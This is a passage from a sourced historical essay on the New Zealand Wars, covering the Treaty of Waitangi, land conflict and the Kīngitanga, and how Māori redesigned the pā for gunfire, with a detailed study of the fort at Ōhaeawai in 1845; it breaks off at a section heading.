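# Māori military adaptation in the New Zealand Wars

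## The wars of 1845–1872 and the two sides

The New Zealand Wars were a series of campaigns between 1845 and 1872 in which some Māori, the indigenous people of New Zealand, fought the British Empire and the colony that British settlers were building there. Almost all the fighting took place in the North Island. Britain sent regular regiments, warships and artillery. Māori relied above all on the pā, a type of fort they had built for centuries. They redesigned it for gunfire by digging it into the ground and adding trenches and covered shelters. Historians call this the gunfighter pā, or modern pā. Several times, the defenders of such a fort sheltered through a heavy bombardment and then repelled a British assault. The Crown (here, the British imperial and colonial governments and their forces) won in the end, and it took a great deal of Māori land.

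David Green, in *General information about New Zealand Wars and Conflicts* (2017), a paper from Te Puni Kōkiri, the ministry for Māori development, counts more than 20 separate but related conflicts in the decades after 1840. One lasted a couple of hours and another went on for years. All of them were contests between Māori authority and that of the British or the colonists, and most were also fights over land. The disputes over authority and land both go back to a treaty.

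### Hapū, iwi and the Treaty of Waitangi

Māori had no central government in 1840. The most important political unit was the hapū, a kin group of one hundred to several hundred people that held and defended its own territory and built its own fortifications. Several related hapū made up an iwi, or tribe. Hapū of the same iwi sometimes fought each other but united to defend tribal territory against outsiders, according to Rāwiri Taonui's *Tribal organisation* in Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia. Each hapū followed its own rangatira, or chief, so nobody could sign a treaty for all the hapū or order them all to war.

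Britain wanted Māori consent all the same. British subjects were arriving in growing numbers, and the New Zealand Company, a private settlement venture, was about to bring many more. The government sent Captain William Hobson of the Royal Navy to negotiate. Neither he nor his secretary had legal training, according to Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki*, and the work was hurried. At four in the afternoon on 4 February 1840 Hobson gave an English draft to the missionary Henry Williams. Williams and his son Edward worked through the night and had a Māori text ready by nine the next morning. Between 43 and 46 rangatira signed at Waitangi, in the Bay of Islands, on 6 February. More than 500 Māori had signed by the end of the year, and only 39 of them put their names to a sheet in English, as the Waitangi Tribunal explains in *Signing of te Tiriti*.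 (The Tribunal is the standing commission that hears Māori claims against the Crown.)

The English and Māori texts of the Treaty of Waitangi differ on the points that later led to war. In the first article of the English text, the chiefs cede "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty". In the Māori text, they give the Queen *kāwanatanga*. Missionaries had made this word from "governor", and Māori knew it from the New Testament, where it described the office of men like Pontius Pilate. In the second article, the English text guarantees Māori undisturbed possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. The Māori text guarantees *tino rangatiratanga*, which the scholar Hugh Kawharu translated as "the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship". A chief who read only the Māori text could reasonably conclude that he had accepted a governor and kept his own authority.

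In *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014), the Tribunal concluded that the northern chiefs who signed the Treaty that month did not give up sovereignty. Hobson and his agents told the chiefs that the governor would control British subjects and so protect Māori, but did not clearly explain that Britain meant to make and enforce law over everyone. The Tribunal reasoned that an agreement consists of what both parties assented to, so it cannot include an intention that one of them never explained. The finding covers only those chiefs and leaves open how the Crown later acquired the sovereignty it now exercises. As evidence on the other side, NZHistory, the government's history website, notes that Williams spent much of the night of 5 February discussing the Treaty with the chiefs and suggested no changes to the text, which some people take as a sign that he did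 not think it seriously misleading. But NZHistory also suggests that the spoken explanations, on which the Tribunal's case mostly rests, may have mattered more than the written wording.

However the Treaty of Waitangi should be read, the British and the Māori signatories came away with incompatible ideas of who governed. In May 1840 Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the whole country, although some of the most powerful rangatira, including Pōtatau Te Wherowhero of the Waikato tribes, had never signed.

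### Land and the Māori King

The Treaty also gave the Crown the sole right to buy Māori land, which might have protected Māori from private speculators. NZHistory's *Māori King movement origins* describes how officials instead used the monopoly to buy aggressively, at first in open meetings and by the late 1840s through secret deals. Deals with sellers who did not speak for all the owners set Māori against each other. In 1854 meetings in Taranaki and Waikato resolved to sell no land within certain boundaries, and those who joined swore to uphold the ban on pain of death. That August Rāwiri Waiaua and four other men died near New Plymouth for trying to sell. According to NZHistory's *A line in the sand*, the government responded by stationing British troops in the town.

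Political power, like land, was passing to the settlers. An act of 1852 gave the colony a parliament with a lower house elected by settlers. Settlers outnumbered Māori by 1858, and ministers answerable to parliament gradually took over Māori affairs from the governor.

Some Māori who had visited England thought British strength came from having a single sovereign, and proposed that Māori have one too. From 1853 Mātene Te Whiwhi of Ngāti Raukawa travelled the central North Island looking for a king. One great chief after another turned him down, according to Rahui Papa and Paul Meredith in Te Ara's *Kīngitanga*. Te Kani-a-Takirau of the East Coast replied that his mountain was not one that travels, and that he had inherited his kingship from his ancestors. Te Wherowhero finally became King in 1858. His movement, the Kīngitanga, set out to unite the tribes and hold their land. Chiefs who joined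 pledged their territory to him and gave up ultimate authority over it, which bound their people to resist further sales.

The government treated the new King as a rival to Queen Victoria and an obstacle to its land purchases. Te Wherowhero did not see his position that way, according to NZHistory, although some of his supporters did. He had advised two governors, and in 1849 he had signed an agreement to provide military protection for Auckland, then the colonial capital. He died after two years as King, and his son Tāwhiao succeeded him.

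### The campaigns

- Northern War, 1845–46. Hōne Heke and Te Ruki Kawiti, who led part of the Ngāpuhi iwi, attacked the Bay of Islands town of Kororāreka in March 1845, after Heke had repeatedly felled the British flagstaff there. British troops and other Ngāpuhi under Tāmati Wāka Nene fought them until the following January.
- Wellington and Whanganui, 1846–47. Disputed land in the Hutt Valley led to fighting with Ngāti Toa and their allies. Governor George Grey arrested the Ngāti Toa leader Te Rauparaha, and his troops pursued Te Rangihaeata into the hills. In 1847 Māori from up the Whanganui River attacked Whanganui town.
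- First Taranaki War, 1860–61. Governor Thomas Gore Browne sent troops to back a disputed land purchase at Waitara, which Te Rangitāke of Te Ātiawa, also called Wiremu Kīngi, opposed. It ended in a ceasefire without a winner, and fighting resumed in 1863.
- Waikato War, 1863–64. On 12 July 1863 British troops crossed the Mangatāwhiri River to invade the heartland of the Kīngitanga. By April 1864 the King's forces had fallen back to the south, into what became known as the King Country.
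- Tauranga, 1864. Ngāi Te Rangi under Rāwiri Puhirake repelled a British assault on Pukehinahina, or Gate Pā, and later lost at Te Ranga.
- Later wars, 1864–72. Colonial forces and Māori allies of the Crown did most of the fighting against followers of Pai Mārire, a new Māori faith, then against Riwha Tītokowaru in South Taranaki (1868–69) and Te Kooti (1868–72). The last shots came on 14 February 1872, by the date given on the historian Danny Keenan's website, *Wars Without End*.

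British attacks on Māori fortifications dominated the campaigns up to 1864, as Cliff Simons notes in *Soldiers, Scouts & Spies*, his military history of that period. From the end of 1864, the fighting became steadily more irregular.

Responsibility for starting the fighting differs from war to war. Derek Leask, in *Atlas of the New Zealand Wars* (2025), traces the northern fighting to the chiefs' frustration at losing authority, influence and wealth when Hobson moved the capital from the Bay of Islands to Auckland. Heke and Kawiti attacked Kororāreka, but the Waitangi Tribunal (2024) has found that the Crown was the aggressor in the conflict that followed. The Tribunal found that the felling of the flagstaff was a demand for talks about relative authority, and that the Crown refused the talks and attacked pā and villages. In the *Waikato Raupatu Claims Settlement Act 1995*, the Crown acknowledges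 that it did grave injustice by sending its forces into the Waikato and that it unfairly labelled the people there as rebels.

The death toll is uncertain. NZHistory's battle-by-battle figures total 2,154 deaths among Māori who fought against the government and 745 on the Crown's side, but it warns that its source sometimes overstated Māori losses. Te Ara gives a rougher estimate of 2,000 Māori opponents of the Crown, 560 British and colonial troops and 250 of the Crown's Māori allies. The ratio of deaths varied greatly between wars. In the north in 1845–46, the count is 94 Māori opponents and 82 on the Crown's side, while in Waikato and the Bay of Plenty in 1863–64 it is 619 and 162.

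### Two kinds of army

Britain sent full-time soldiers. Simons ranks the British Army and the Royal Navy of the time among the best in the world, and both could draw on a large industrial economy for guns, ships and stores and could campaign in any season. The army of 1845 was essentially that of a generation earlier, but by the 1860s it had rifled muskets, rifled artillery and steamships, so Māori engineers were designing against an enemy whose equipment kept improving. The colony also raised its own forces, at first militia and volunteers and, from 1867, the Armed Constabulary, which took over much of the fighting as the imperial regiments went home. The last regiment left in 1870.

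Despite its resources, this army often knew little about the country it was fighting in. European charts showed almost nothing of the interior of the North Island in 1840, and British commanders began campaign after campaign by asking for better maps. The government in London, which decided how many troops and how much money to commit, knew even less. Leask cites a despatch predicting a general war, which Governor Grey wrote on 30 November 1861 and the Colonial Office received on 19 February 1862. A reply might take another ten weeks. Ministers could not question a governor's account while it still mattered, so in practice they had to trust him whether or not he was reliable.

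The Māori who opposed the Crown were part-time fighters because they also had to plant, harvest, hunt and fish. Keeping enough men in the field was a constant worry, and they were usually short of war supplies. Leask estimates that, at the height of the Waikato War, the Kīngitanga could keep perhaps 2,000 of the 4,000 people it mobilised under arms at any one time. Whole communities supplied the fighters with food, shelter and ammunition. Many fighters already had experience with firearms from the Musket Wars, the intertribal fighting of the 1820s and early 1830s. They knew the country, occupied the centre of the island and could move about more easily than the Crown's troops.

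Māori forces had no general staff. Each hapū came under its own chiefs, and a larger force was a coalition that had to be negotiated and held together. The Taranaki war of 1860 began with Te Rangitāke's own people. Iwi from further south then joined him, and in time so did Ngāti Maniapoto and Waikato from the north, who had no land at stake at Waitara. The Kīngitanga made this kind of help easier to arrange, but the movement had needed five years to find a chief willing to be king, and it had little power to conscript anyone.

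Māori fought on both sides in every one of these wars. Those who fought for the Crown are often called kūpapa, a word that some now use with disdain. They had their own reasons for fighting. In the north, Nene's Ngāpuhi fought Heke's Ngāpuhi. In the Hutt Valley and at Whanganui, rival claims to land had divided Māori before the troops arrived. In 1864, Māori from the lower Whanganui River defeated a Pai Mārire force on Moutoa Island, in the river. The lawyer and historian Ron Crosby, whom Simons cites, thinks the Crown might not have won without such allies.

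### What the evidence is and how it leans

Most of the surviving documents are British. Officers wrote reports, kept diaries and later published memoirs, sometimes to justify what they had done. Royal Engineers and surveyors drew plans because the army wanted to understand what it faced, especially after its heavy losses at Ōhaeawai in 1845. The first volume of Leask's atlas, which covers 1834 to 1864, reproduces many of these maps but only three plans drawn by Māori. These show Kawiti's pā at Ruapekapeka, the ownership of land at Waitara and the rifle pits at Kaitake, and Māori probably drew even these because Europeans asked for them. No map in the volume shows how Māori engineers planned a fort among themselves.

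Leask accepts that the maps lean towards a British view of the wars but considers the bias manageable, because surveyors habitually drew the ground as it was. That seems right for the length and layout of trenches. The omissions are harder to correct for. The army made no official plan of the successful Māori attack at Boulcott's farm in 1846, or of its own defeat at Puketakauere in 1860, and Leask suspects that in each case a good plan would have embarrassed the officer who decided against one. An unofficial map and other documents partly fill the gap. Embarrassment cannot be the whole explanation, because surveyors carefully measured Ōhaeawai and Gate Pā, where British assaults had failed. The record is fuller for forts than for fights in the open, which may make Māori warfare look more static than it was.

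Much of the detail in later histories comes from James Cowan, a journalist who grew up near the Ōrākau battlefield and published a two-volume, state-funded history in 1922–23. Cowan walked the battlefields and interviewed surviving veterans of both sides, who were by then very old and describing events from at least fifty years earlier. He saw the wars as a heroic age whose quarrels everyone had forgiven, and wrote little about why people had fought. Simons still considers his battle accounts enormously valuable.

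Historians have since argued over how well Māori did. In a 1986 book, James Belich presented Māori commanders as the strategic equals of the British and much closer to winning than earlier writers had suggested, and this soon became the standard view. Simons calls the book a key reference point but objects to how the wars are popularly remembered. He decided to write his own book after hearing a radio host insist that Māori never lost a battle, though they lost many.

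Tribal histories supply some of what the official papers lack. Iwi have combined oral accounts with documents in their claims to the Waitangi Tribunal, though some historians criticise the resulting histories for judging the past by present-day concerns. The Māori record contains little military detail. Simons looked for evidence of how Māori gathered intelligence and found almost nothing in writing and an oral record that was seldom specific enough. Historians therefore often have to infer what a pā's builders intended from what they built. Archaeology can help because memory and career interests don't distort physical evidence such as trenches, but farmers have destroyed many of the sites by ploughing and grazing.

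## Firearms and Māori fortification before 1845

The people who settled New Zealand around the start of the fourteenth century had no tradition of building forts. Archaeologists have recently dated palisade posts from swamps in the Waikato to establish when fort-building began in that district. According to New Zealand Geographic's *The Pā Builders*, pā (forts) spread there in the 1500s, when the population was growing and cold, wet weather was ruining crops of kūmara (sweet potato). The team found no posts from the 1600s, but found signs of rebuilding from the early 1700s. Communities may have built the first pā to protect the kūmara they stored over winter. Researchers have recorded more than 7,000 pā across the country.

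### High ground, fences and platforms

Builders looked for a hill or, failing that, a cliff, swamp or river bank. They cut the slope into terraces, dug ditches across the easy approaches and heaped the earth on the inner side as a rampart, with a palisade on top. The ethnographer Elsdon Best measured a ditch near Waitōtara for "Matai-taua Pa at Paua-taha-nui", a chapter of his book on pā (New Zealand Electronic Text Collection). He estimated that the ditch and bank together made an obstacle at least 18 feet high, without the palisade. Defenders stood on raised platforms behind the palisade and threw things down or thrust with spears that Stockley (2020), in *The Musket Wars*, puts at six metres or longer.

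These forts suited warfare with almost no projectile weapons. Māori did not regularly use bows or slings and fought mostly hand to hand. Best writes in another chapter, *The Modern Gun-Fighter's Pa* (NZETC), that a man could stand a hundred feet from a besieged pā in safety. The warriors on the platforms were just as safe from him, so they could fight in full view. Attackers had to reach the fence and burn it, climb it or pull it down, unless they could starve the defenders, foul their water or trick their way in. Campaigns were short, because the men had to go home for the kūmara harvest. Many hill pā had no water, and Charles Darwin, who visited in 1835, concluded that their builders had expected hurried raids, not long sieges.

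### Muskets, potatoes and cannon

Māori first got muskets from European whalers and merchants. In the first battle where they are known to have used them, at Moremonui in 1807 or 1808, the side with muskets lost. Ngāti Whātua ambushed about 500 Ngāpuhi on a beach and overwhelmed them while they struggled to reload. Hongi Hika, one of the Ngāpuhi who escaped, decided that muskets could still be decisive if used well. In 1820 he travelled to England, where the King gave him gifts. On the way home he traded most of them in Sydney for 300 muskets, according to NZHistory's *Hongi Hika*, and so set off an arms race.

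Muskets were expensive. Te Ara's *Valuable introductions* records that between 1814 and 1827 one cost as much as 200 baskets of potatoes or 15 pigs, before the price settled at 120 baskets or 10 pigs. Powder and lead were an extra cost. Ngāpuhi made captives grow crops for sale, then used the proceeds to buy muskets, with which they took more captives. *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley 1997), a thesis on Māori use of European weapons, collects visitors' estimates of 500 muskets among Ngāpuhi at the Bay of Islands in 1820 and, from a missionary in 1826, "many thousand" there and at the Thames. Most were cheap trade guns, and even the better army muskets misfired about three times in ten.

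Māori used potatoes to feed war parties as well as to pay for the wars. Kūmara was subject to tapu, or ritual restriction. Women and slaves could not harvest it, so fighting men had to be home for the harvest. Anyone could grow potatoes, which also yielded more and kept longer. A war party supplied with potatoes could stay away for months and besiege pā that earlier raiders had left alone.

Māori took time to learn how to fight with muskets. In 1821, at Mauinaina beside the Tāmaki River, Ngāti Pāoa charged Hongi's musketeers with traditional weapons and at first drove them back. Hongi rallied his men in an old Māori wedge formation, and Bentley thinks some of them fired while others reloaded. His opponents could respond only by charging again, and they died in large numbers. But Ngāpuhi kept raiding in the same way after their enemies had muskets too, and lost whole expeditions in 1826 and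 1827. By about 1830 almost every tribe had muskets, and Te Papa, the national museum, describes uneasy truces between them.

NZHistory's *Musket Wars* estimates that 20,000 Māori died in the wars, while Stockley estimates up to 40,000. Both figures are rough, but the whole Māori population was only about 100,000 to 120,000. Bentley counts forty major tribal migrations. In 1835 two displaced tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, invaded the Chatham Islands, where they killed about 300 Moriori, whose law forbade killing, and enslaved many of the rest. The fighting also emptied the Auckland isthmus for a time. Ngāti Whātua later offered land there to Governor Hobson, partly to put settlers between themselves and Ngāpuhi, and the town that grew there became the base for the invasion of the Waikato. Matthew Wright, whose history of the wars Jeffrey Paparoa Holman reviewed in New Zealand Books,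 argues that muskets were not the sole cause and points to the economic changes that came with European trade.

By the 1830s chiefs were also competing for ships' cannon. Ngāti Pou had taken six from the *Boyd* in 1809 after killing its crew, but trade supplied many of the later ones, often through Europeans who had married into a hapū. Two 12-pounders cost £40 in Sydney in 1840, the price of about 65 tons of potatoes. Some chiefs traded land for cannon. In 1833 Te Rauparaha of Ngāti Toa accepted a gun, which turned out to be defective, from a whaling captain, partly in return for what he took to be the right to collect wood and water at Wairau. But the document he signed gave away the whole plain. Settlers tried to take possession in 1843, and a number of them died in the fight that followed.

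Bentley's thesis counts about seventy cannon held by 34 Māori chiefs by 1840. Simons cites Bentley's catalogue of 165 cannon, which Bentley calls only a portion of the total. The two counts may cover different periods. By either count, many Māori communities had owned or faced artillery before the British Army used any against them.

Two sieges in 1832 tested the value of cannon. At Ōtūmoetai, near Tauranga, a Ngāpuhi expedition found that its cannon did little damage from a safe distance, and that moving them closer exposed the crews to musket fire. Kawiti, who later became famous for the forts he built against the British, saw this himself. At Ōtaka, in Taranaki, the defenders, Te Āti Awa and a handful of European traders, fired stones from three ships' cannon. They held out for several weeks against a much larger Waikato force, which lost perhaps 350 to 400 men. The besiegers learned to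 dig trenches close to the fence, where the cannon could not hit them.

### What gunfire changed

In 1820 a chief at Kaipara told the missionary Samuel Marsden that a pā they were passing no longer gave any protection, despite its commanding site. Enemies had fired into it from beyond the range of the defenders' spears. Muskets had turned most of the strengths of such forts into weaknesses. One warrior said that men on the platforms were "shot down like pigeons". Bullets came in through the gaps left for spears, and the rounded outline made it hard for defenders to concentrate their fire.

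Many communities moved down to level ground, where attackers had to approach across the open. A hillside gave attackers cover, and another hill might overlook the fort. Builders often chose the bank of a stream, which secured the water supply. This mattered more once potatoes made long sieges possible.

Māori dug a trench inside the fence, where a man could fire and then duck to reload. The usual arrangement, according to Best, was a strong main palisade with a lighter one, the pekerangi, about thirty inches in front of it. The pekerangi stopped a foot or more above the ground, so defenders in the trench could push their muskets through loopholes at the foot of the main palisade and fire under the pekerangi while attackers were still trying to break through it.

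Builders also covered the palisade with bundles of green flax, which were three to four inches thick according to *Notes on the art of war as conducted by the Maori* (Best, 1904). The flax hid the defenders and stopped or slowed musket balls that might have come between the posts. To get past the flax, Hongi sent a man forward to chop a hole in it, then shot anyone who appeared there, using five muskets that four attendants carried and loaded for him.

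The outline of the pā also changed. Straight sides let a row of defenders fire volleys, and bastions projecting from the corners let others fire along the outside of the palisade. This flanking fire hit attackers from the side as they tried to climb the palisade, cut through it or dig under it.

Travellers, missionaries and later historians record most of these features before the Northern War. The examples below come from Best's chapters and from Bentley.

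| Feature | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Flax covering on the palisade | Wairarapa | 1820 |
| Earth wall that stopped musket balls | Mauinaina | 1821 |
| Stone wall with projections like bastions and openings for muskets | Mawe, near Waimate | 1834 |
| Level site, with a zigzag double palisade and an earth bank behind it | Darwin's general description | 1835 |
| Trench inside the fence, partly covered, with projecting angles | Kawakawa, Bay of Islands | 1836–39 |

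The evidence varies in quality. The accounts of the Wairarapa and Mauinaina are later compilations, and Darwin got his description from the missionary William Williams. The defenders in the Wairarapa did not yet own guns, so either flax coverings were older than muskets or the defenders had heard about muskets before they owned any. Māori also kept using older kinds of pā. A British party captured three on the Taranaki coast in 1834, and its surgeon described the strongest as a clifftop village of fenced terraces.

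The rua, an underground shelter roofed with timber and earth, is the hardest feature to date. Simons dates covered shelters and underground hiding places to the Musket Wars. Best knew of roofed pits dug for warmth in older pā, but he links the deeply covered kind to the protection of non-combatants and to European cannon. In Whangarei District Council's *Heritage Talk* (2023), the archaeologist James Robinson discusses why gunfighter pā, which probably existed from the 1820s, are so hard to find in the ground before 1845, when they seem to appear fully formed, with bunkers and tunnels. Best offers the possible reason that the banks and ditches of the musket period were much smaller than older ones and so have survived less well. The safest reading is that trenches, flax, flanking fire and some form of covered shelter were all in use before 1845, but nobody can yet show that a complete system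 of bombproof shelters existed before then.

Some of the ideas may have come from Europeans. Best thought that Māori had borrowed the use of sandbags and of traverses, the banks that divide a trench. But Williams had asked a chief about a similar feature, a row of spurs on the inner side of an earth bank. The chief explained that if two or three men were shot, the spurs would hide the bodies from their neighbours, who might otherwise lose heart. At Onawe, in the South Island, Māori firmly denied that any European had helped with their fort. Europeans did live and fight alongside Māori, and the traders at Ōtaka built their own cannon into its defences, so they probably gave some advice.

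Attackers kept finding new ways to assault pā. At Mauinaina, Hongi had a timber platform built so that his best marksmen could shoot over the earth wall. At Kaiapohia, in the South Island, Te Rauparaha's men spent months digging saps, or approach trenches, up to the palisade and piling dry brush against it. The garrison set fire to the brush while the wind was blowing away from the pā, but the wind changed, the palisade burned and the fort fell.

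### The comparison with Zulu and Aboriginal warfare

Simons compares Māori with two peoples who changed their tactics much less. He writes that the Zulu despised the musket as a coward's weapon. By the war of 1879 they had been in contact with Boers and then the British for at least forty years, but they still aimed to kill at close quarters with a short stabbing spear. They destroyed a large British force this way at Isandlwana. At Rorke's Drift, which began the same day, about 150 men with rapid-firing rifles held off up to 4,000 Zulu, killing an estimated 600 and losing 17. Aboriginal Australians, in frontier fighting between the 1780s and 1830s, took up tomahawks and put steel tips on their spears but otherwise fought as before. Simons quotes three reasons for this: their warfare was ritualised, their economy could not support long campaigns, and nobody had the authority to impose a change.

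He thinks Māori society was more disposed to take up new technology, and notes that muskets were not tapu. Māori also had centuries of experience with earthworks and, by 1840, a generation's practice with guns. The first explanation is nearly circular. It also makes the process sound smoother than it was. Ngāti Toa made little use of their first muskets, and Ngāpuhi kept raiding in the old way for too long.

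The point about tapu needs qualifying, because some Māori carved their muskets to bind them spiritually to their owners, and Bentley shows that tribes named their cannon, treated them with reverence and continued to fire them when chiefs died. But these practices did not restrict who could use a gun, and women and children reloaded muskets in the trenches. In Simons's own account, the Zulu were held back by their beliefs about how an honourable man ought to kill, not by a taboo on the weapon.

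Trade helps to explain the contrast with Aboriginal Australians, since Māori had crops, pigs and flax that passing ships wanted. It does not explain why the Zulu changed little, since in Simons's view they could have bought muskets in large numbers. Central authority does not explain the difference either, because Māori changed far more than the Zulu without having a king or a single army, as the Zulu did. Skill with earthworks explains the form of the Māori response but not the decision to buy guns, and Simons gives no information about Zulu or Aboriginal fortification that would allow a comparison.

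A generation of practice seems to have been the most important factor in how Māori adapted to firearms. They first faced muskets fired by other Māori, whose guns were as unreliable as their own, and had years to copy whatever worked. But this practice came from having bought guns, so it cannot explain why Māori began buying them.

The three peoples also faced different enemies. The Zulu of 1879 charged breech-loading rifles, which fired far faster than anything the British had in 1845, and Aboriginal groups fought armed settlers and police more often than armies. Simons chose two cases that contrast with the Māori one, but other cases are more similar. Stockley describes how Korea made the musket its army's main weapon soon after Japanese musketeers invaded in 1592, and Bentley lists gun wars in Hawaii, Tahiti, Tonga and Samoa. Compared with these cases, the Māori adoption of guns looks fairly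 ordinary, but the redesign of the pā stands out.

Stockley also describes a case where adopting firearms early was not enough. The Mughals of India relied on muskets for generations but kept the old matchlock, and a smaller Persian army with better guns and training defeated them in three hours. The pā of the 1830s had withstood muskets and ships' cannon, but most of those cannon were light and short of proper ammunition, and the pā had not yet faced a British siege train.

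## How a gunfighter pā worked: Ōhaeawai, 1845

In May 1845 British troops attacked the pā at Puketutu, in the Bay of Islands district, with rockets but no cannon. They brought cannon to the next pā, at Ōhaeawai, a few miles away. Its garrison held out for more than two weeks, and when the troops tried to storm the pā on 1 July, the defenders shot down more than a hundred of them in a few minutes.

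The pā belonged to Pene Taui, a chief of Ngāti Rangi. According to a Māori account in the magazine *Te Ao Hou* (National Library of New Zealand, 1956), Kawiti wanted to fight in his own territory, but Taui insisted on his. The site had a serious defect. According to Cowan's *The New Zealand Wars* (1922), guns could fire down into the fort from Puketapu, a hill about a third of a mile to the north-west and some 300 feet higher. Kawiti marked out new lines that more than doubled the size of Taui's stockade. He also supervised the hauling of the timber, mostly puriri, a native tree so hard that settlers called it ironwood. The finished fort was about 100 yards long and 40 wide.

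Colonel Henry Despard, who commanded the British, had just arrived from Sydney with part of the 99th Regiment. He had seen no active service for 30 years, according to *Ungentlemanly Warfare* (Foy, 2023), a thesis on irregular fighting in the wars. Sources put his force at 596 rank and file, excluding officers (Cowan), 615 men (Auckland Museum) or 630 (The Cyclopedia of New Zealand's *The Fight At Ohaeawai*). His Ngāpuhi ally Tāmati Wāka Nene had another three or four hundred men in the area. Despard began with two brass 6-pounders and two 12-pounder carronades, which were short, light naval guns. He later sent for a 32-pounder from HMS *Hazard*.

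The size of the garrison is less certain. Māori told Cowan that no more than 100 men were in the pā when the British stormed it. In a later book, *Hero Stories of New Zealand*, Cowan put the garrison at not quite half the British force, which could mean nearly 300. Both figures may be right for different days, because men kept moving between the pā and Kaikohe, five or six miles behind it.

### What the guns could do to timber and earth

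Gunners named a cannon after the weight of the solid iron ball it fired. A 6-pound ball was about three and a half inches across and a 32-pound ball just over six. Solid shot did its damage by impact rather than by exploding, so it worked best against rigid, upright targets such as walls, ships and ranks of men.

At the same speed, a 32-pound ball carried more than five times the energy of a 6-pound ball. It spread that energy over about three times the area, so each square inch of timber took about 1.75 times as much. A light ball might lodge in a thick puriri post or make a hole in it, while a heavy one could break the post. Even with heavy guns, gunners needed many hits close together to open a gap wide enough for troops. At Ruapekapeka the following January, 18- and 32-pounders eventually smashed posts more than a foot thick and knocked some of the shallower ones out of the ground.

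A ball that hits an earth bank pushes soil aside, slows and stops, and the defenders can shovel the soil back afterwards. Even a heavy gun has to hit the same part of a thick bank repeatedly to cut through it, and its shot can't hit people who are below ground level behind the bank.

To reach those people, gunners used shells, hollow iron balls filled with gunpowder. The flash of the gun lit a fuse that the gunner had cut to burn for a certain time. If the fuse was too short, the shell burst in the air, and if it was too long, the shell could bury itself and waste much of its blast in the soil. A howitzer lobbed shells over a fence in a fairly low arc, while a mortar threw them high so they could drop steeply into a trench or onto a roof. The small shells of a field force carried too little powder to do much damage to a thick layer of logs and earth.

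The British at Ōhaeawai tried to get round this problem with gas. Colour-Sergeant Hattaway of the 58th Regiment recalled that two old soldiers filled empty shell cases with a poisonous substance that they expected to leave the defenders senseless. The gunners fired the shells from mortars to land them in the trenches and shelters, but they had no visible effect on the defenders. Cowan, who records the story, could not find out what the shells contained.

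War rockets were iron tubes of propellant attached to long sticks. They could frighten people and set fire to dry thatch, but were too erratic to hit the same post twice. According to the *Te Ao Hou* account, the British used them at Ōhaeawai with little success.

### From the outer fence to the shelters

Attackers first met the pekerangi, a fence that stood 10 to 15 feet high at Ōhaeawai. The builders set whole trees at short intervals, placed saplings and split timber between them, and tied everything together with cross-rails and forest vines. Above the usual gap at the foot, they padded the fence with flax to a height of eight or ten feet as protection against musket balls. The fence also delayed attackers while they were under fire, and Auckland Museum repeats a common comparison with the barbed wire of twentieth-century battles.

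Cannonballs went through flax easily, and men with axes could cut the vines if they survived long enough. Better small arms were also a threat. Colonel Mould of the Royal Engineers, whom Best quotes in a chapter on the NZETC site, examined flax screens in the 1860s. He thought they would deflect a bullet from an Enfield rifle at short range but might not stop it.

The main palisade, the *kiri-tangata* or "warrior's skin", stood three feet behind the pekerangi. Many of its posts were whole puriri trunks a foot or more thick, set about five feet into the ground. When the British later demolished the fort, one captain could not get his arms round the largest. This fence had to stop solid shot and men. Enough heavy shot on one spot would have broken it, but Despard had only one heavy gun, which arrived late.

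The builders made loopholes in the inner fence by cutting V-shaped notches in neighbouring posts at ground level. Anyone who got over the outer fence was trapped in front of them. Lieutenant George Phillpotts of the *Hazard* died there. In 1919 Rawiri te Ruru told Cowan that his own uncle, Horotai, had pushed a gun barrel through a loophole until it touched Phillpotts's chest, and fired.

The musketeers fired from an earth step in a trench five or six feet deep and four or five feet wide, just behind the main palisade. Musket balls and direct cannon fire passed over anyone who stepped down.

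The guns on Puketapu were a greater danger because they fired downwards, but from 300 feet up and a third of a mile away, the angle was only about ten degrees. A ball that just cleared a ten-foot fence at that angle would pass well above a man crouching a few feet behind it and hit the ground nearly 60 feet beyond the fence, or somewhat less because its path curved. To hit the bottom of a trench about as deep as it was wide, a shot had to come in at 45 degrees or more, which required a mortar. Cowan says that few of the garrison were hit even after the guns went up the hill.

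A straight trench is also vulnerable because one shot fired along it, or one shell dropped into it, may hit many people. The builders therefore left traverses about every two yards, so that a shell would mostly harm the people in the bay where it fell. Narrow gaps let one man at a time pass between bays. Rihara Kou, who fought at Ōhaeawai when he was about twelve, told Cowan that people could go right round the pā in the trench, "winding in and out".

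These passages slowed everyone down, but the garrison needed them to move towards an attack without climbing into the open. The fort was at least 280 yards round, so 100 evenly spaced defenders would have stood about three yards apart, too thinly spread to stop a determined attack on one corner.

Along at least part of the front, a third line of timber stood behind the trench, with the excavated soil heaped against its outer side. It gave the people inside some protection from shot that had passed through both fences, and another barrier to defend if soldiers broke in.

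The rua, or underground shelters, were behind this line. Cowan describes pits usually six feet deep, the largest about 30 feet by 20. The museum says each held 15 to 20 people, so five to seven would have been enough for a garrison of 100. The rua protected people from shells and falling shot, and from the midwinter rain that soaked the British in their tents. A heavy enough shell could break through a roof, but the garrison was more likely to come up too late, since nobody can watch for an assault from underground. The storming party at Ōhaeawai formed up only about 100 yards away, less than a minute's run, so lookouts had to stay at the fence and the way from shelter to trench had to be short.

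The fort had bastions on every face and at two corners to provide flanking fire. A bastion is more exposed than a straight wall because an enemy can fire at it from several sides, and if it falls, the fence beside it loses its flanking fire. The defenders also mounted four old ship's guns, the largest 9-pounders.

The last part of the design was a way out. Forest lay close to the pā, and the ground fell away on every side but the north, where the British camped. Foy argues that Despard's troops could not move through the bush well enough to besiege the pā properly. There were also too few of them. A ring 500 yards from the centre of the fort would have been about 3,100 yards long, so even with nobody asleep, cooking or working the guns, there would have been only one British soldier every five yards. Nene's men would have helped, but a small group leaving at night would still have had a good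 chance of escaping. A larger or more patient army could have closed the ring and trapped the garrison with limited food and water.

Few of these parts were unique to Māori. Cowan points out that British troops in Burma in 1824 met jungle stockades of whole tree trunks, which they had to breach with artillery. He also cites a traveller's description of a Mandan village on the upper Missouri, where the ditch ran inside the fence so that warriors could reload in it. These examples count against Belich's claim, made in a 1998 television series, that Māori invented trench warfare. Despard erred in the opposite direction when, according to Foy, he inspected the captured pā and declared that Kawiti could not have built it without European help.

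### A bombardment without visible results

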